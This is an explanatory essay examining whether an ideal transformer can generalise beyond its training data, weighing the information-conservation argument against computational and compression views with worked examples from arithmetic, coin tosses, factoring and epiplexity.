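# Can an ideal transformer generalise beyond its training distribution? The "information is conserved" argument examined

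## What the question means: sequence models, training distributions and four ways to go beyond them

Most large language models, including GPT, Claude and Llama, are transformers, a type of neural network. In their basic training, they predict what comes next in a stretch of text, an enormous number of times. Because this training fits the model to existing text, people have long argued over whether the model can do anything that the text does not already contain. The conservation argument is a well-known answer based on information theory. According to this argument, processing data cannot create information, so even a perfect model can only give back patterns from its training data. How strong the argument is depends on what "perfect" and "beyond" mean, and people commonly confuse the several meanings of each word.

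### Predicting the next token

A transformer reads text as tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single characters from a fixed vocabulary. Given a sequence of tokens, it computes a score for every token that might come next, and the softmax function turns those scores into probabilities that add up to one. The textbook *Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) gives a toy example with a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the model gives a probability of 0.44 to "all", 0.33 to "the", 0.15 to "your" and 0.08 to "that".

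The training text supplies the correct token, which is "all". The cross-entropy loss at that position is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to that token. With base-2 logarithms, the loss is measured in bits, and here it is about 1.18 bits. If the text had continued with "that", the loss would have been 3.64 bits. An optimisation procedure then adjusts the network's weights slightly to lower the average loss, and training moves on by one token, always using the real text as context rather than the model's own guesses. During generation, a program instead samples a token from the model's probabilities, appends it to the text and repeats. The model's context therefore soon includes its own output, and one odd token can lead to a sequence unlike anything in the training data.

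Now suppose that the training texts come from some probability distribution P over whole sequences, the training distribution. Multiplying the model's next-token probabilities together gives its own probability Q(x) for each whole sequence x. The expected loss then splits in two:

L(Q) = Σ P(x) log₂ 1/Q(x) = Σ P(x) log₂ 1/P(x) + Σ P(x) log₂ P(x)/Q(x)

The first sum on the right does not involve the model; the second is never negative, and is zero only when Q = P.

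So the expected loss is lowest when the model equals the training distribution. The second sum, called the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how much a wrong model adds to the expected loss. For a fair coin, a model that gives heads a probability of 0.9 has an average loss of 1.74 bits per toss, compared with 1 bit for a model that gives 0.5. Kim, de Wynter and colleagues (2026) prove the identity in this form in *Foundation-Preserving Optimization in Generalized Eigenspace*. They also argue, from known results on what transformers can approximate, that a large enough transformer has some setting of its weights that brings the divergence arbitrarily close to zero, if the vocabulary and sequence length are fixed.

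The dataset is a finite sample from the training distribution. From the dataset, one can only count how often each token comes next after a given run of tokens. *Tracing LLM Behavior to the Training Data with Empirical Next-Token Distributions* (2026) uses the term "empirical next-token distributions" for the results of such counts. These can differ greatly from the training distribution, as an example from arithmetic shows. In *Self-Improving Transformers Overcome Easy-to-Hard and Length Generalization Challenges*, Lee, Schwarzschild and colleagues (2025) trained a small transformer on two million correct sums of numbers with one to ten digits. There are about 8 × 10¹⁹ pairs of ten-digit numbers alone, so the dataset held at most one such pair in forty trillion. A model that fitted only the counts would be a lookup table with no answer to a new sum, while a model that fitted the distribution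 would correctly add any two numbers of up to ten digits.

### Three meanings of "ideal"

The sum-adding model that fits its distribution exactly is a perfect-fit model. The term describes the finished model, regardless of how it came about or how much data and computing it took. *Position* (Reizinger, Ujváry and colleagues, 2024) argues that theorists should study large language models as if they were close to this state, which it calls the saturation regime. In that regime, the loss on fresh data from the training distribution has reached its minimum, and the interesting questions are about what this minimum does not determine.

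An ideal learner with unlimited computing power is different because it has to draw conclusions from a finite dataset. One precise version considers every possible program, discards those that fit the data badly and favours the shortest of the rest. Given two million correct sums, such a learner would very probably settle on ordinary addition, and it could then add seventy-digit numbers, which the training distribution never produces.

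The ideal learner changes again if its computing time is limited. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) considers all programs that can assign probabilities to data, and generate samples, within a fixed number of steps. It defines the best learner as the one that minimises the length of the program plus the expected number of bits needed to encode the data with its help. For example, a dataset might contain products of two 300-digit primes, each product followed by its two factors. With unlimited time, a learner could factor a new product by trying every divisor. No known method lets an ordinary computer factor such numbers in a reasonable time, so the best learner within a realistic budget would have to treat most digits of the factors as close to random, even though it could check a proposed answer with a single multiplication.

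Much of the dispute comes from confusing these ideals. The perfect-fit model matches the training distribution by definition, but it does not follow that the ideal learner can only imitate its data, as the seventy-digit sums show. Optimists make a similar mistake when they credit an actual chatbot with the ideal learner's ability to extract the rule of addition from a modest number of examples. A trained transformer is none of the three ideals, because its dataset and network are finite and its optimiser may stop well short of the best weights.

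### Four meanings of "beyond"

The weakest way to go beyond the data is to handle a new string from the same distribution. The sum 48,210,377 + 5,906,118 is almost certainly not among the two million examples, but the same distribution could have produced it. Statisticians call this generalisation, and few critics of language models deny that it happens.

Handling a new combination of known parts is harder. Suppose we remove from the training data every sum in which a 7 and an 8 share a column that also receives a carry. The remaining data still contain 7 + 8 without an incoming carry, and carries into other columns, but never the two together. Gray (2026), in *Transformers Can Learn Rules They've Never Seen*, ran an experiment of this type with chains of two operations on small integers. Each training run covered 48 of the 49 ordered pairs of seven operations. On the four missing pairs that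 Gray analysed in detail, nearest-neighbour prediction scored 0% and a kernel method at most 18.2%, and the transformer beat both. The parts can also be whole skills. *Out of Support, Not Out of Reach* (Tong, Zeng and Zhang, 2026) analyses long tasks that never occur in training but break down into steps that do. A model can carry out such a task step by step, though errors accumulate. The analysis assumes that the model is given the plan and leaves open how it would find one.

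Inputs can also fall outside the support, which is the set of sequences to which the training distribution gives a probability above zero. For the addition data, every sum with an eleven-digit number is outside the support. So are sums with the carries that someone deliberately deleted, so a new combination may or may not be outside the support. Support is a property of whole sequences, not of the words in them. Tong and colleagues give the example of an Indian English speaker who writes "please revert with the numbers", meaning "reply". "Revert" is common in text about code, but if training never paired it with the task of replying, the instruction is outside the support for that task.

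Matching the training distribution leaves a model's predictions outside the support undefined, but a real transformer still computes some output there. The softmax gives every token a probability above zero, so the model could produce the correct answer to an eleven-digit sum by luck. To generalise, it must give that answer most of the probability. In the addition experiment, Lee and colleagues had the model answer sums one digit longer than before, discarded suspiciously short answers, trained it on the rest and repeated. After sixty rounds, it was right more than 98% of the time on numbers of up to seventy digits. By then the model's own answers had widened its training distribution far past ten digits, so the result is about the training loop as much as the model.

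For addition, we know which sums are in the support of the training distribution because someone wrote the program that generated them. Human writing has no such program, so nobody can say whether a proof that no one has written yet has zero probability under "the distribution of human text" or just a very small probability. This is why some arguments about whether a chatbot has left its training distribution have no definite answer.

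The last meaning is showing a skill or finding a truth that nobody who produced the data had. This is separate from whether the model leaves the support of the training distribution. Adding two seventy-digit numbers lies outside the ten-digit data, yet any patient clerk can do it. Suppose instead that the two million sums are the homework of schoolchildren who each get one answer in ten wrong. If the mistakes are random, a model that fits all the homework and always gives its most probable answer could beat every child without leaving the support. Lee and colleagues use the word "transcendence" for a student model that goes slightly past the difficulty of its teacher's data, and they cite chess transformers that sometimes outplayed everyone in their training games. Proving a theorem that nobody had proved would be a much stronger case.

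### Bits, programs and preferences

The views that follow rely on four technical notions, and single-digit addition illustrates the first two. Entropy measures how uncertain one is about an outcome before seeing it. It is the probability-weighted average of log₂(1/p) over the possible outcomes, where p is each outcome's probability. Of the 100 possible pairs of digits, 45 produce a carry when added, so for a random pair the entropy of "carry or no carry" is 0.99 bits, just under the 1 bit of a fair coin flip.

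Mutual information is the number of bits by which knowing one variable reduces uncertainty about another. If the first digit is 0 there is never a carry, and if it is 9 there is a carry nine times in ten. Averaged over all ten possible values, knowing the first digit reduces the entropy of the carry from 0.99 to 0.71 bits, so the mutual information between the two is 0.28 bits. Knowing both digits removes the uncertainty. The conservation argument relies on the data processing inequality, which is a theorem about mutual information.

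Both notions need probabilities. A fixed string has zero entropy, however intricate it is, because there is no uncertainty about it. Kolmogorov complexity applies to a single string, and is the length of the shortest program that outputs the string and then stops. The complete table of sums of two numbers of up to ten digits has about 10²⁰ lines, but a program of a few lines can print it, so its Kolmogorov complexity is tiny. Most strings cannot be compressed like this. By a counting argument that Finzi and colleagues review, fewer than one in a thousand strings of a million bits has a program at least ten bits shorter than itself. Changing the programming language changes these lengths by at most a constant. The definition does not count running time, although a computer printing a billion lines a second would need about three thousand years to finish the table.

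Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour one hypothesis over others that fit the data equally well. For example, a learner might add numbers in the ordinary way, or it might keep only the last ten digits of each number before adding. The two rules agree on all the training data, where no number has more than ten digits, so they have the same loss. But for 30,000,000,005 + 4, ordinary addition gives 30,000,000,009 and the other rule gives 9. A learner that favours short programs would choose ordinary addition, because the instruction to discard digits takes extra bits.

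Real transformers have less convenient biases. Lee and colleagues found that when their models went wrong on problems longer than the training examples, the answers were often too short. Transformers do seem able to represent the right rule. *ALTA* (2024) describes an addition program compiled directly into transformer weights, which answered every test sum correctly for numbers of up to fifty digits. The smallest version of the program that handles a training set of three-digit sums already works for any length. Learning such a rule through training is less reliable. In *Transformers Can Achieve Length Generalization But Not Robustly* (2024), networks trained on sums of up to forty digits reached more than 98% accuracy at a hundred digits, but that was the best of ten attempts. Success depended heavily on how the researchers encoded the position of each digit and laid out the sums, even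 though neither choice changes the arithmetic in the data.

There are four competing views on whether a transformer can generalise beyond its training distribution. The conservation view is that processing a dataset cannot add to what the dataset reveals about its source. The computation view is that a learner with limited time does gain something when computation makes explicit what the data only implied. The compression view is that the shortest description of a dataset is often a rule, which also applies to cases beyond the examples. The recombination view is that the transformers people actually train, as opposed to ideal learners, mostly reassemble pieces of their training data.

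## The case that information is conserved

A short theorem supports the conservation view, but the intuition is much older. In ID the Future's podcast *Why Intelligence is Necessary to Explain Nature's Functional Information* (2026), the mathematician and philosopher William Dembski and his interviewer trace it to 1843, when Ada Lovelace wrote that Charles Babbage's planned mechanical computer had no pretensions to originate anything. The physicist Léon Brillouin wrote in 1962 that a computing machine transforms known information but creates none.

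Events in the world leave traces in text, training turns that text into a language model's weights, and the weights produce new text. According to the argument, if the training text is the model's only contact with the world, its output cannot reveal more about the world than the training text did.

### From the world to the output

Suppose someone tossed a fair coin and three witnesses each wrote down the result. Each witness had a one in ten chance of being wrong, independently of the others. A model is trained on these three reports alone. Let W (for "world") be the result of the toss, D the reports, θ the trained model's weights, and Y its output.

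The theorem's one condition is that each stage depends on the earlier stages only through the stage just before it. Once we know the reports, the weights give us no further information about the coin, because training used no other information about it. Random choices during training and sampling do not break this condition, because they are unrelated to the coin.

The proof uses the chain rule for mutual information. What two variables together reveal about W is what one of them reveals, plus what the other adds once we know the first. The rule works in either order:

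I(W; D, θ) = I(W; D) + I(W; θ | D)

I(W; D, θ) = I(W; θ) + I(W; D | θ)

The weights add nothing once we know the data, so I(W; θ | D) = 0. Setting the two right-hand sides equal gives

I(W; D) = I(W; θ) + I(W; D | θ)

The last term is what the data would still reveal to someone who already had the weights. It cannot be negative, so I(W; θ) ≤ I(W; D). The same reasoning applied to the step from weights to output gives the full data processing inequality:

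I(W; Y) ≤ I(W; θ) ≤ I(W; D)

In the coin example, a single report carries 0.53 bits about the toss, and the three reports together carry 0.86 bits, which is the limit for any model trained on them. The output of a model that always gives the majority verdict carries 0.82 bits. It is right 97.2% of the time, while each witness is right 90% of the time. The limit depends on the dataset as a whole, so a model can stay within it and still be more reliable than every one of its sources.

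The inequality does not depend on the size of the model, which is a large part of its appeal to critics of scaling. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) applies it to a model answering a question. The right answer may depend on both the prompt and context that the prompt leaves out. Information about the answer can be lost when the prompt omits that context, when the model summarises the prompt internally, and when it turns that summary into an output. Therefore no model's output can contain more information about the right answer than the prompt does. If someone asks whether a medicine is safe for them and does not mention an allergy, using a bigger model does not supply that missing information.

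*Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* (2026) makes a similar argument about numerical records. A business report might describe a table of daily sales as "slightly up over the winter", which leaves the February median uncertain. A model that has only the description must be at least that uncertain about the median, and Fano's inequality, a standard result, turns that uncertainty into a minimum error rate. The bound contains no term for the number of parameters, the size of the corpus or the computing time spent on an answer.

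### Shortest programs and perfect imitation

Kolmogorov complexity provides a version of the argument that needs no probabilities and applies to a single file. Let x be the dataset, and let f be the program that trains a model on x and prints some output. Then

K(f(x)) ≤ K(x) + K(f) + c

This holds because we can join the shortest program that prints x to the shortest program for f with a few fixed lines of code that pass x to f. The result is a program that prints f(x), so the shortest program for f(x) cannot be longer. The constant c is the length of the connecting lines. Random numbers count as input too, so a sampler that uses a thousand coin tosses can add about a thousand bits. *Large Language Models are Shannon Lossy Compressors Not Solomonoff Induction Estimators* (Zenil, Uthamacumaran and Ozelim, 2026) also cites results by Leonid Levin that extend this kind of limit to certain random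 transformations.

The code that trains a transformer is short compared with its training data. So if a model's output is complex in this sense, almost all of the complexity must come from the data or from random numbers. This limits the output's complexity but not its length, since a program of a few lines can print correct sums forever.

Another version of the argument concerns imitation. Expected loss is lowest when the model equals the training distribution, so no model can achieve a better expected likelihood than the source. For example, a model that perfectly fits a single witness gives the true result of Monday's toss a probability of 0.9. If it samples from its own probabilities, it will be wrong as often as the witness. Finzi and colleagues report that people often conclude from this limit that a model cannot learn any structure that was not used to generate the data. They accept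 the mathematics but dispute the conclusion.

Training a model on its own output does not improve it if imitation is the only goal. Suppose a model Q generates text and a successor R trains on it. Q is now the training distribution, so the best possible successor is R = Q. Zenil and colleagues conclude that any improvement must come from something in the training loop other than imitation, such as a test of which outputs are good.

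### No free lunch

Another argument rests on the no-free-lunch theorems, which the physicist and computer scientist David Wolpert proved in the 1990s. They show that, averaged over all possible problems, every learning algorithm performs equally well on cases it has not seen.

*The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) gives a small example. Every morning for three days, someone predicts whether their oatmeal will be tasty, based only on the previous days. There are 8 possible histories and 128 possible methods of prediction. Every method makes no mistakes in one history, one mistake in three, two mistakes in another three, and three mistakes in the last. Averaged over the 8 histories, the error rate is therefore one half for every method, including the method that always expects yesterday's result to repeat and the method that always expects it to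 change.

Giving the 8 histories equal weight is the same as tossing a fair coin each morning, so the days already seen carry zero bits about the next day. By the data processing inequality, no way of processing those days can produce any information about it. This no-free-lunch result therefore follows from the inequality when the data are independent of what the learner wants to predict.

*What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* (Wolpert, 2020) applies the theorems to cross-validation, the standard practice of comparing several methods on held-out data and choosing the one that did best. "Anti-cross-validation" chooses the one that did worst. Over all possible target functions, anti-cross-validation beats cross-validation as often as the reverse, when each win is weighted by its size. No scientist would use anti-cross-validation, but Wolpert argues that the preference for cross-validation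 depends on an assumption about the world that nobody has managed to write down.

### The search for a search

Dembski turned a related idea into what he calls the law of conservation of information. Its main claim, stated in an early paper, *The Conservation of Information*, is that finding a successful search takes at least as much information as completing the original search. His best-known use of the law is against evolutionary biology. He is a prominent advocate of intelligent design, the view that an intelligent cause best explains some features of life and the universe. In *Nature's Missing Law of Information*, he compares his law to the second law of thermodynamics because both describe what cannot happen.

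Dembski works through a small case in *Conservation of Information Made Simple* (Evolution News & Views, 2012). There are six items, and the target is item 6. Rolling a die finds it with probability 1/6. A machine that delivers item 6 with probability 1/2 and each of the others with probability 1/10 does better, but it is one of six similar machines, each favouring a different item. If we pick a machine blindly, the chance of picking the right one and then getting item 6 from it is 1/6 × 1/2 = 1/12. He concludes that the search has become harder.

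That calculation leaves out the other five machines, which can also deliver item 6. Together they contribute 5/6 × 1/10 = 1/12, so the total is 1/6, the same as with the die. Choosing blindly among better searches neither helps nor hurts here. In Dembski's general version, raising the probability of success from p to q requires something that has a probability of at most p/q, so the probability of succeeding this way is at most q × p/q = p.

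*The Famine of Forte* (Montañez, 2016) generalises these ideas. In it, a search problem has three parts: a finite set of possible answers, a hidden target set within it, and an "information resource", such as a training set, that the algorithm can consult. Let p be the probability of hitting the target with a random guess. Montañez proves that a given algorithm can succeed with probability q or more on at most a fraction p/q of all such problems. With one target among a million answers, an algorithm can have at least an even chance of success on at most two problems in a million.

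The proof holds the information resource fixed and averages over every possible target. Any algorithm then has an average success probability of p, because giving more probability to some answers leaves less for others. If the average is p, at most a fraction p/q of the values can be q or higher, just as a class with an average mark of 1% can have at most 2% of its pupils scoring 50 or more. *The Futility of Bias-Free Learning and Search* (Montañez, Hayase and colleagues, 2019) defines an algorithm's bias towards a target as its success rate minus the rate of random guessing, and proves that the biases over all targets of a given size add up to zero. In Dembski's example, the machine has a bias of +1/3 towards item 6 and −1/15 towards each of the other five items.

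Montañez points out that his result does not assume a uniform distribution over real problems, the assumption for which no-free-lunch theorems are usually criticised. But it counts every pairing of a target with an information resource, including those in which the resource is misleading. For the addition example, this would mean pairing two million correct sums with every possible rule for arithmetic, almost all of which contradict them. Across all these pairings, the data are therefore independent of the target by construction. The theorem limits how many pairings are favourable, but not how often favourable ones occur in practice.

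The same paper proves that when the data carry information about the target, the probability of success has an upper bound that grows with the mutual information between the two. In Montañez's example, a learner must label 100 unseen items with fewer than ten mistakes. Specifying such a labelling takes about 59 bits. If every target is equally likely and the training data carry 20 bits about the target, the probability of success is at most 21/59, or about 36%. If the data carry 59 bits or more, the bound no longer rules out a success probability of 1. So even within the conservation framework, a learner can do very well on cases it has never seen, provided that its data carry enough information about them.

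### Applying the argument to language models

Montañez (2025) applied the argument to language models in *Large Language Models, Model Collapse, and the Conservation of Information*, a guest lecture at Baylor University on 14 November. Montañez (2026) gave a talk with the same title at the Computer Laboratory in Cambridge on 17 February. In the abstract, he asks whether language models are "perpetual information machines", which produce endless coherent and correct text from finite training data. He answers that they are not "rational, information-generating entities", drawing on philosophy, statistics, information theory and machine learning.

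The comparison with perpetual motion is weaker than it sounds. A perpetual motion machine would break a law of physics, but a program can print correct sums forever without breaking any law of information. Montañez's published theorems also leave the central question about language models open. To prove that a transformer must fail at some task, one would need to show that its training data carry too little information about the answers, and whether they do depends on the task and the data.

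Dembski goes further on the ID the Future podcast, arguing that conservation of information shows that AI systems cannot become superintelligent by learning from themselves. There he states the law as P(E) ≥ P(E | A) × P(A), where E is an unlikely event and A is something that makes it likely. For example, rain makes wet ground certain, so rain cannot be more probable than wet ground. He also half-jokingly challenges a language model to prove a new theorem good enough to earn someone tenure.

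AI systems have since proved theorems of that standing, and Dembski's inequality never ruled this out. If E is the discovery of a proof, A can be a model trained on several centuries of mathematics. The inequality implies only that such a model was very unlikely to arise by blind chance, which nobody disputes. It also applies to human mathematicians, whose training was just as unlikely to come about by chance. Nothing in the probability calculation supports Dembski's treatment of purposeful agents as a completely different case.

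### The reply that real problems have structure

The standard reply to the no-free-lunch theorems is that they average over all possible functions, almost all of which are random noise. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023) prove in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity* that, with high probability, no classifier of limited size can do noticeably better than chance on a large dataset with random labels. The theorems' pessimistic conclusion follows from the incompressibility of random labels.

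Goldblum and colleagues used trained neural networks to compress the labels of real datasets, both tables and images. For the images and most of the tables, the result was far smaller than random labels would allow. They then turned tables about subjects such as airline delays and advertising clicks into images and gave them to networks designed for vision. The networks still favoured the correct labels over random ones, although the tables had no spatial structure. The language model GPT-3 gave much higher probabilities to number sequences that a short formula could generate, and even untrained language models with random weights gave such sequences higher probabilities. Goldblum and colleagues conclude that real problems and neural networks share a preference for simplicity, which is why one kind of network can learn so many different things.

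Wolpert had already answered the reply that real problems are not uniformly distributed. He does not believe that all problems are equally likely, and he uses the uniform distribution only as a mathematical tool. He objects that a non-uniform distribution does not by itself justify any particular algorithm, because the algorithm has to match that distribution. In his view, people who argue from algorithmic complexity simply assume that simple problems are more likely, then find that algorithms with the same bias do well.

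The experiments with real data partly answer this objection, because they measure the match rather than assume it. They cannot prove that future problems will also be compressible, but no evidence about the past could. Sterkenburg and Grünwald argue that a uniform distribution amounts to assuming that learning is impossible. They accept the more modest lesson that no method can learn from data without some inductive bias. A method can still be justified relative to a chosen set of hypotheses, in the sense that it will do well if that set contains something close to the truth. *Statistical learning theory and Occam's razor* (2023) defends the same position and accepts that no set of hypotheses has an absolute justification.

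The no-free-lunch theorems apply to every learner, including human scientists, so they give no special reason to expect transformers to fail. They do show that the data alone never determine how a learner treats unseen cases, which also depends on its inductive bias.

### What the inequality rules out

The data processing inequality, by contrast, does rule some things out completely. Suppose someone tosses another fair coin on Friday, after the training corpus has closed. Nothing in the corpus depends on the result, so the corpus and anything computed from it carry zero bits about it. A model may guess a single toss correctly, but over many such tosses it will be right about half the time. This applies to the perfect-fit model, to an ideal learner with unlimited computing power and to any transformer, as long as the corpus is its only source. The same goes for a password that a stranger chose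 at random and never wrote down.

Friday's coin toss is unpredictable because it is independent of the data, not because it lies in the future. An eclipse in 2090 also comes after the corpus ends, but astronomical records already contain nearly all the information needed to predict it.

Models can produce new bits, too. *Destruction is a General Strategy to Learn Generation* (2026) describes a mirror image of the data processing inequality. Processing destroys information when different messages lead to the same result, and generates information when one message can lead to several results. A model that samples a thousand random digits has generated over 3,300 bits that were not in any dataset. But those bits carry no information about Friday's coin or anything else outside the model.

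The inequality is trivial for mathematical facts. In the factoring example, the factors of a given product of two 300-digit primes are fixed, even if nobody knows them, so their mutual information with any dataset is zero. The inequality then reduces to 0 ≤ 0, whether or not a model can find the factors.

### Three assumptions in the popular version

The popular version of the argument is that a model trained on human writing can only give back what humans put into it. Getting from the theorem to that conclusion requires three additional assumptions.

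The argument assumes that the model has no other input. Zenil and colleagues write the bound as I(M; Y) ≤ I(M; D, B), where M is the unknown mechanism behind the observations D, and B is any background information the learner has. B can include knowledge that researchers built into the network, and new observations raise the limit further. A model given a photograph of Friday's coin can report the result, and the theorem still holds because the photograph is now part of the data. *Language Is an Insufficient Substrate for Quantitative Reasoning* considers a similar objection, that a user could put the numerical record into the model's context. Part of its response is that the model would still process the record using patterns learned from prose. That may be true, but it is a claim about inductive bias, so it needs support from experiments rather than from the data processing inequality.

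Some defenders of conservation count these extra inputs as human too. *Model Collapse without Human Intelligence*, a blog post on a York University website, argues that when a language model uses a proof checker such as Lean, the intelligence comes from the people who designed the checker. Those people wrote its rules, but they didn't know in advance which proofs would pass, and a thermometer's reading depends on the temperature, which no person supplied. Zenil and colleagues therefore treat sensor readings, failed experiments and proof checkers as ways for a system to learn that its current model is wrong.

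Another assumption is that computing power does not matter. The inequality limits how much information any procedure could extract from the data, however long it runs. Zenil and colleagues illustrate the effect of limited time with a list that contains a single 1 among zeros. If the list has 1,024 places and the 1 is equally likely to be in any of them, the whole list carries 10 bits about the 1's position. A program with time to inspect only 512 places gets 5.5 bits on average, while one that can inspect them all gets the full 10. The data and the theoretical limit are the same in both cases, so a learner that is still below the limit can find out more about the world just by computing for longer. Epiplexity is one attempt to measure how much a learner with limited time can extract from its data.

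The remaining assumption is that "information" means knowledge or skill. In the York blog post, for example, the conserved quantity is "specified or functional information", which is expected to decline without input from a conscious intelligence. The data processing inequality has no term for function, meaning or consciousness, and a bit about a coin toss counts as much as a bit about the cause of a disease. Finzi and colleagues point to the game-playing program AlphaZero, which learned from the rules of its games without any human examples. The rules and the learning algorithm are both short, so AlphaZero gained almost no information as measured by Kolmogorov complexity, although it plays better than any human.

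## The case that computation turns known data into new usable information

By the standard of the data processing inequality, a mathematical proof adds zero bits of information, because the axioms already determine its conclusion. On the usual philosophical accounts, a statement carries information by ruling out possibilities, and the conclusion of a valid deduction rules out nothing that the premises left open. Yet people learn things from theorems. In the 1970s the Finnish logician Jaakko Hintikka called this the "scandal of deduction". He answered that deduction removes possibilities that look open only to someone who has not yet worked through the premises.

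A sudoku works the same way. The clues of a well-made puzzle allow exactly one solution, so they leave zero bits of uncertainty about the empty squares, but filling them in can still take hours.

The computer scientist Scott Aaronson argued in a 2011 essay, *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, that the missing factor is the amount of computation required. One of his examples compares the largest prime number known at the time with the next prime after it. Each description picks out exactly one number, but people know the first number in a way that they do not know the second, because a computer can quickly print the digits of the first and nobody has a comparably fast method for the second.

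### Ten days of work on a number that everyone had

A product of two primes leaves no uncertainty about its factors, but finding them can take a lot of computing. RSA-896 is a 270-digit example published as a challenge to codebreakers. Weis (2026), in *RSA-896*, gives its two 135-digit factors, which he found with the AI model Claude on 19 September 2026. A computer can check them in a fraction of a second. A reader can check the last three digits by hand, since the factors end in 919 and 489, whose product is 449,391, and RSA-896 ends in 391.

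Finding the factors took far longer. *Can AI Crack RSA Encryption?* (Eisele, 2026) reports that Claude adapted existing factoring software to run on graphics processors (GPUs), and that the run lasted ten days and used about 30 GPU-years. The result was the second factoring record in 16 days, according to *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260* (Ivezic, 2026). It was still the public record on 1 December, according to the monitoring site *Is RSA broken?*. The site estimates that a 2,048-bit number, a common size for encryption keys, would be about 35 billion times harder to factor by the same method.

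No new data about the factors arrived during those ten days, and the Shannon entropy of the factors was zero both before and after the run. Yet everyone learned two primes from it, except an observer with unlimited time, who would already have known them.

A defender of the conservation argument can reply that the number already contained its factors. This is true in the sense that axioms already contain every theorem that follows from them. If the argument means only this, a model could prove any provable theorem and still count as returning only the information it was given.

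### Information that a limited predictor can use

Yilun Xu and colleagues proposed a measure that does register the difference, in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints* (2020). They start from a family V of predictors, such as all neural networks of a certain size. The usable information that X carries about Y is the amount by which access to X lowers the best average loss within the family:

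I_V(X → Y) = H_V(Y) − H_V(Y | X)

Here H_V(Y) is the lowest average loss any predictor in V can reach without X as input, and H_V(Y | X) is the lowest with X as input. If V contains every possible predictor, the difference between them is ordinary mutual information.

Two fair coin tosses show how usable information differs from mutual information. Write 1 for heads and 0 for tails, call the results x₁ and x₂, and let Y be 1 if the coins differ and 0 if they match. The tosses determine Y, so the mutual information is 1 bit. Suppose the predictors can only form a weighted sum of the two results and convert it into a probability. No choice of weights predicts Y better than a constant guess of one half, so the usable information is zero. But if the product x₁x₂ is supplied as a third input, the weighted sum x₁ + x₂ − 2x₁x₂ equals Y, and the usable information rises to 1 bit. The multiplication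 reveals nothing new about the coins, but it puts the data into a form that these weak predictors can use.

So processing can increase usable information, though it can never increase mutual information. Finzi and colleagues see two weaknesses in usable information as a measure. It limits the time a predictor may take to make a prediction but not the time needed to find that predictor, so realistic training may not find the best one in the family. It also measures only how unpredictable the data remain, not how much a learner had to absorb to predict the rest. Epiplexity is their attempt to measure what the learner absorbs.

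### Structure and noise in a two-part message

Epiplexity starts from the best learner with a time limit T, which is the program P* that makes a two-part message as short as possible on average. The first part is the program itself, and the second is the data, encoded with its help:

P* = argmin { |P| + E[log₂ 1/P(X)] }

The length of that program is the epiplexity, and the expected length of the second part is the time-bounded entropy:

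S_T(X) = |P*|  and  H_T(X) = E[log₂ 1/P*(X)]

For a million tosses of a fair coin, the best program is tiny and the second part takes a million bits. If the coin lands heads nine times in ten, the program is still tiny and the second part shrinks to about 469,000 bits. For a string that alternates between 0 and 1, both parts are tiny. None of these datasets has much epiplexity. A dataset has high epiplexity only if a long program shortens the second part by more than the program's own length, and no short program that runs within the time limit does as well.

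The time limit matters because it rules out some short programs that run too slowly. The sum of the two parts is never smaller than the Shannon entropy of the data, and allowing more time never increases the sum. But more time can make the epiplexity much smaller if it lets a short, slow program finish within the limit.

### Reading epiplexity off a loss curve

Nobody can search through all programs, so Finzi and colleagues restrict the search to neural networks. They base their figure on the course of training rather than on the number of bits in a network's weights. Counting those bits would often give far too high a figure, since a huge network trained on a few pages has absorbed very little.

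Suppose a network trains on four batches of a thousand tokens each, and its loss on each batch just before learning from it is 6, 4, 3 and 3 bits per token. If its final loss is 3 bits per token, the excess over the four batches is 3,000 + 1,000 + 0 + 0 = 4,000 bits. This excess is the area between the loss curve and the final loss, and it estimates how much the network has learned. The area is small for random data, where the loss never falls, and for trivial data, where it falls almost at once. To estimate epiplexity, the researchers then vary the network's size and the amount of training to find the combination that gives the shortest two-part message within the computing budget.

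They acknowledge that the method is convenient but not rigorous, because it subtracts one upper bound from another and the difference may not be a bound on anything. Their stricter method, requential coding, trains a "student" network on text sampled from a "teacher" network and counts the bits needed to correct the student at each step. This usually takes two to ten times as long as the simple method. The simple estimate tended to be several times higher, but the two estimates correlated well across the datasets they compared.

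For very large datasets, they combine the simple method with scaling laws, which are formulas fitted to the losses of many earlier training runs. As the computing budget grows, the estimate for a dataset of D tokens approaches

S = β/(1 − β) × D₀^β × D^(1−β)

where β and D₀ describe how quickly the loss falls with more training data. With the constants that they use for language, a trillion tokens of text would contain about 90 billion bits of learnable structure, or 11 gigabytes. That is roughly 3% of the whole two-part message, and the other 97% is detail that the model cannot predict. In smaller experiments with equal budgets, web text had the most epiplexity, followed by chess games. Small images had the least, since over 99% of their information was unpredictable variation in the pixels.

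### How a generator creates apparent randomness

The clearest theorem about computation creating information concerns pseudorandom generators. Such a generator G is a fast program that stretches a random seed of k bits into a longer string of n bits, in such a way that efficient tests can hardly distinguish the string from a truly random one. Let ε be the most by which any efficient test can accept the generator's strings more often than random ones. Finzi and colleagues prove that

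H_Poly(G(U_k)) − H_Poly(U_k) > n − k − nε − c

where U_k is a uniformly random seed, "Poly" means that the observer's computing time may grow only polynomially with the length of the string, and c is a constant.

The proof turns any good predictor of the generator's strings into a test that distinguishes them from random strings. Suppose an efficient program P assigns probabilities to n-bit strings. For each whole number t from 1 to n, a string passes the test if P gives it a probability of at least 2^−(n−t), which means that P could save at least t bits when encoding it. Probabilities add up to one, so at most 2^(n−t) of the 2^n possible strings can pass, and a random string passes with a probability of at most 2^−t. The generator's strings pass with a probability of at most 2^−t + ε, because otherwise the test would distinguish them from random strings. Summing these bounds over t shows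 that P saves no more than about 1 + nε bits on average. The generator's string therefore has a time-bounded entropy of nearly n bits, while the seed has only about k.

If a good pseudorandom generator stretches a 256-bit seed into a million bits, the Shannon entropy of the output is still at most 256 bits, but the output appears to have nearly a million bits of entropy to an observer who can't reconstruct the seed.

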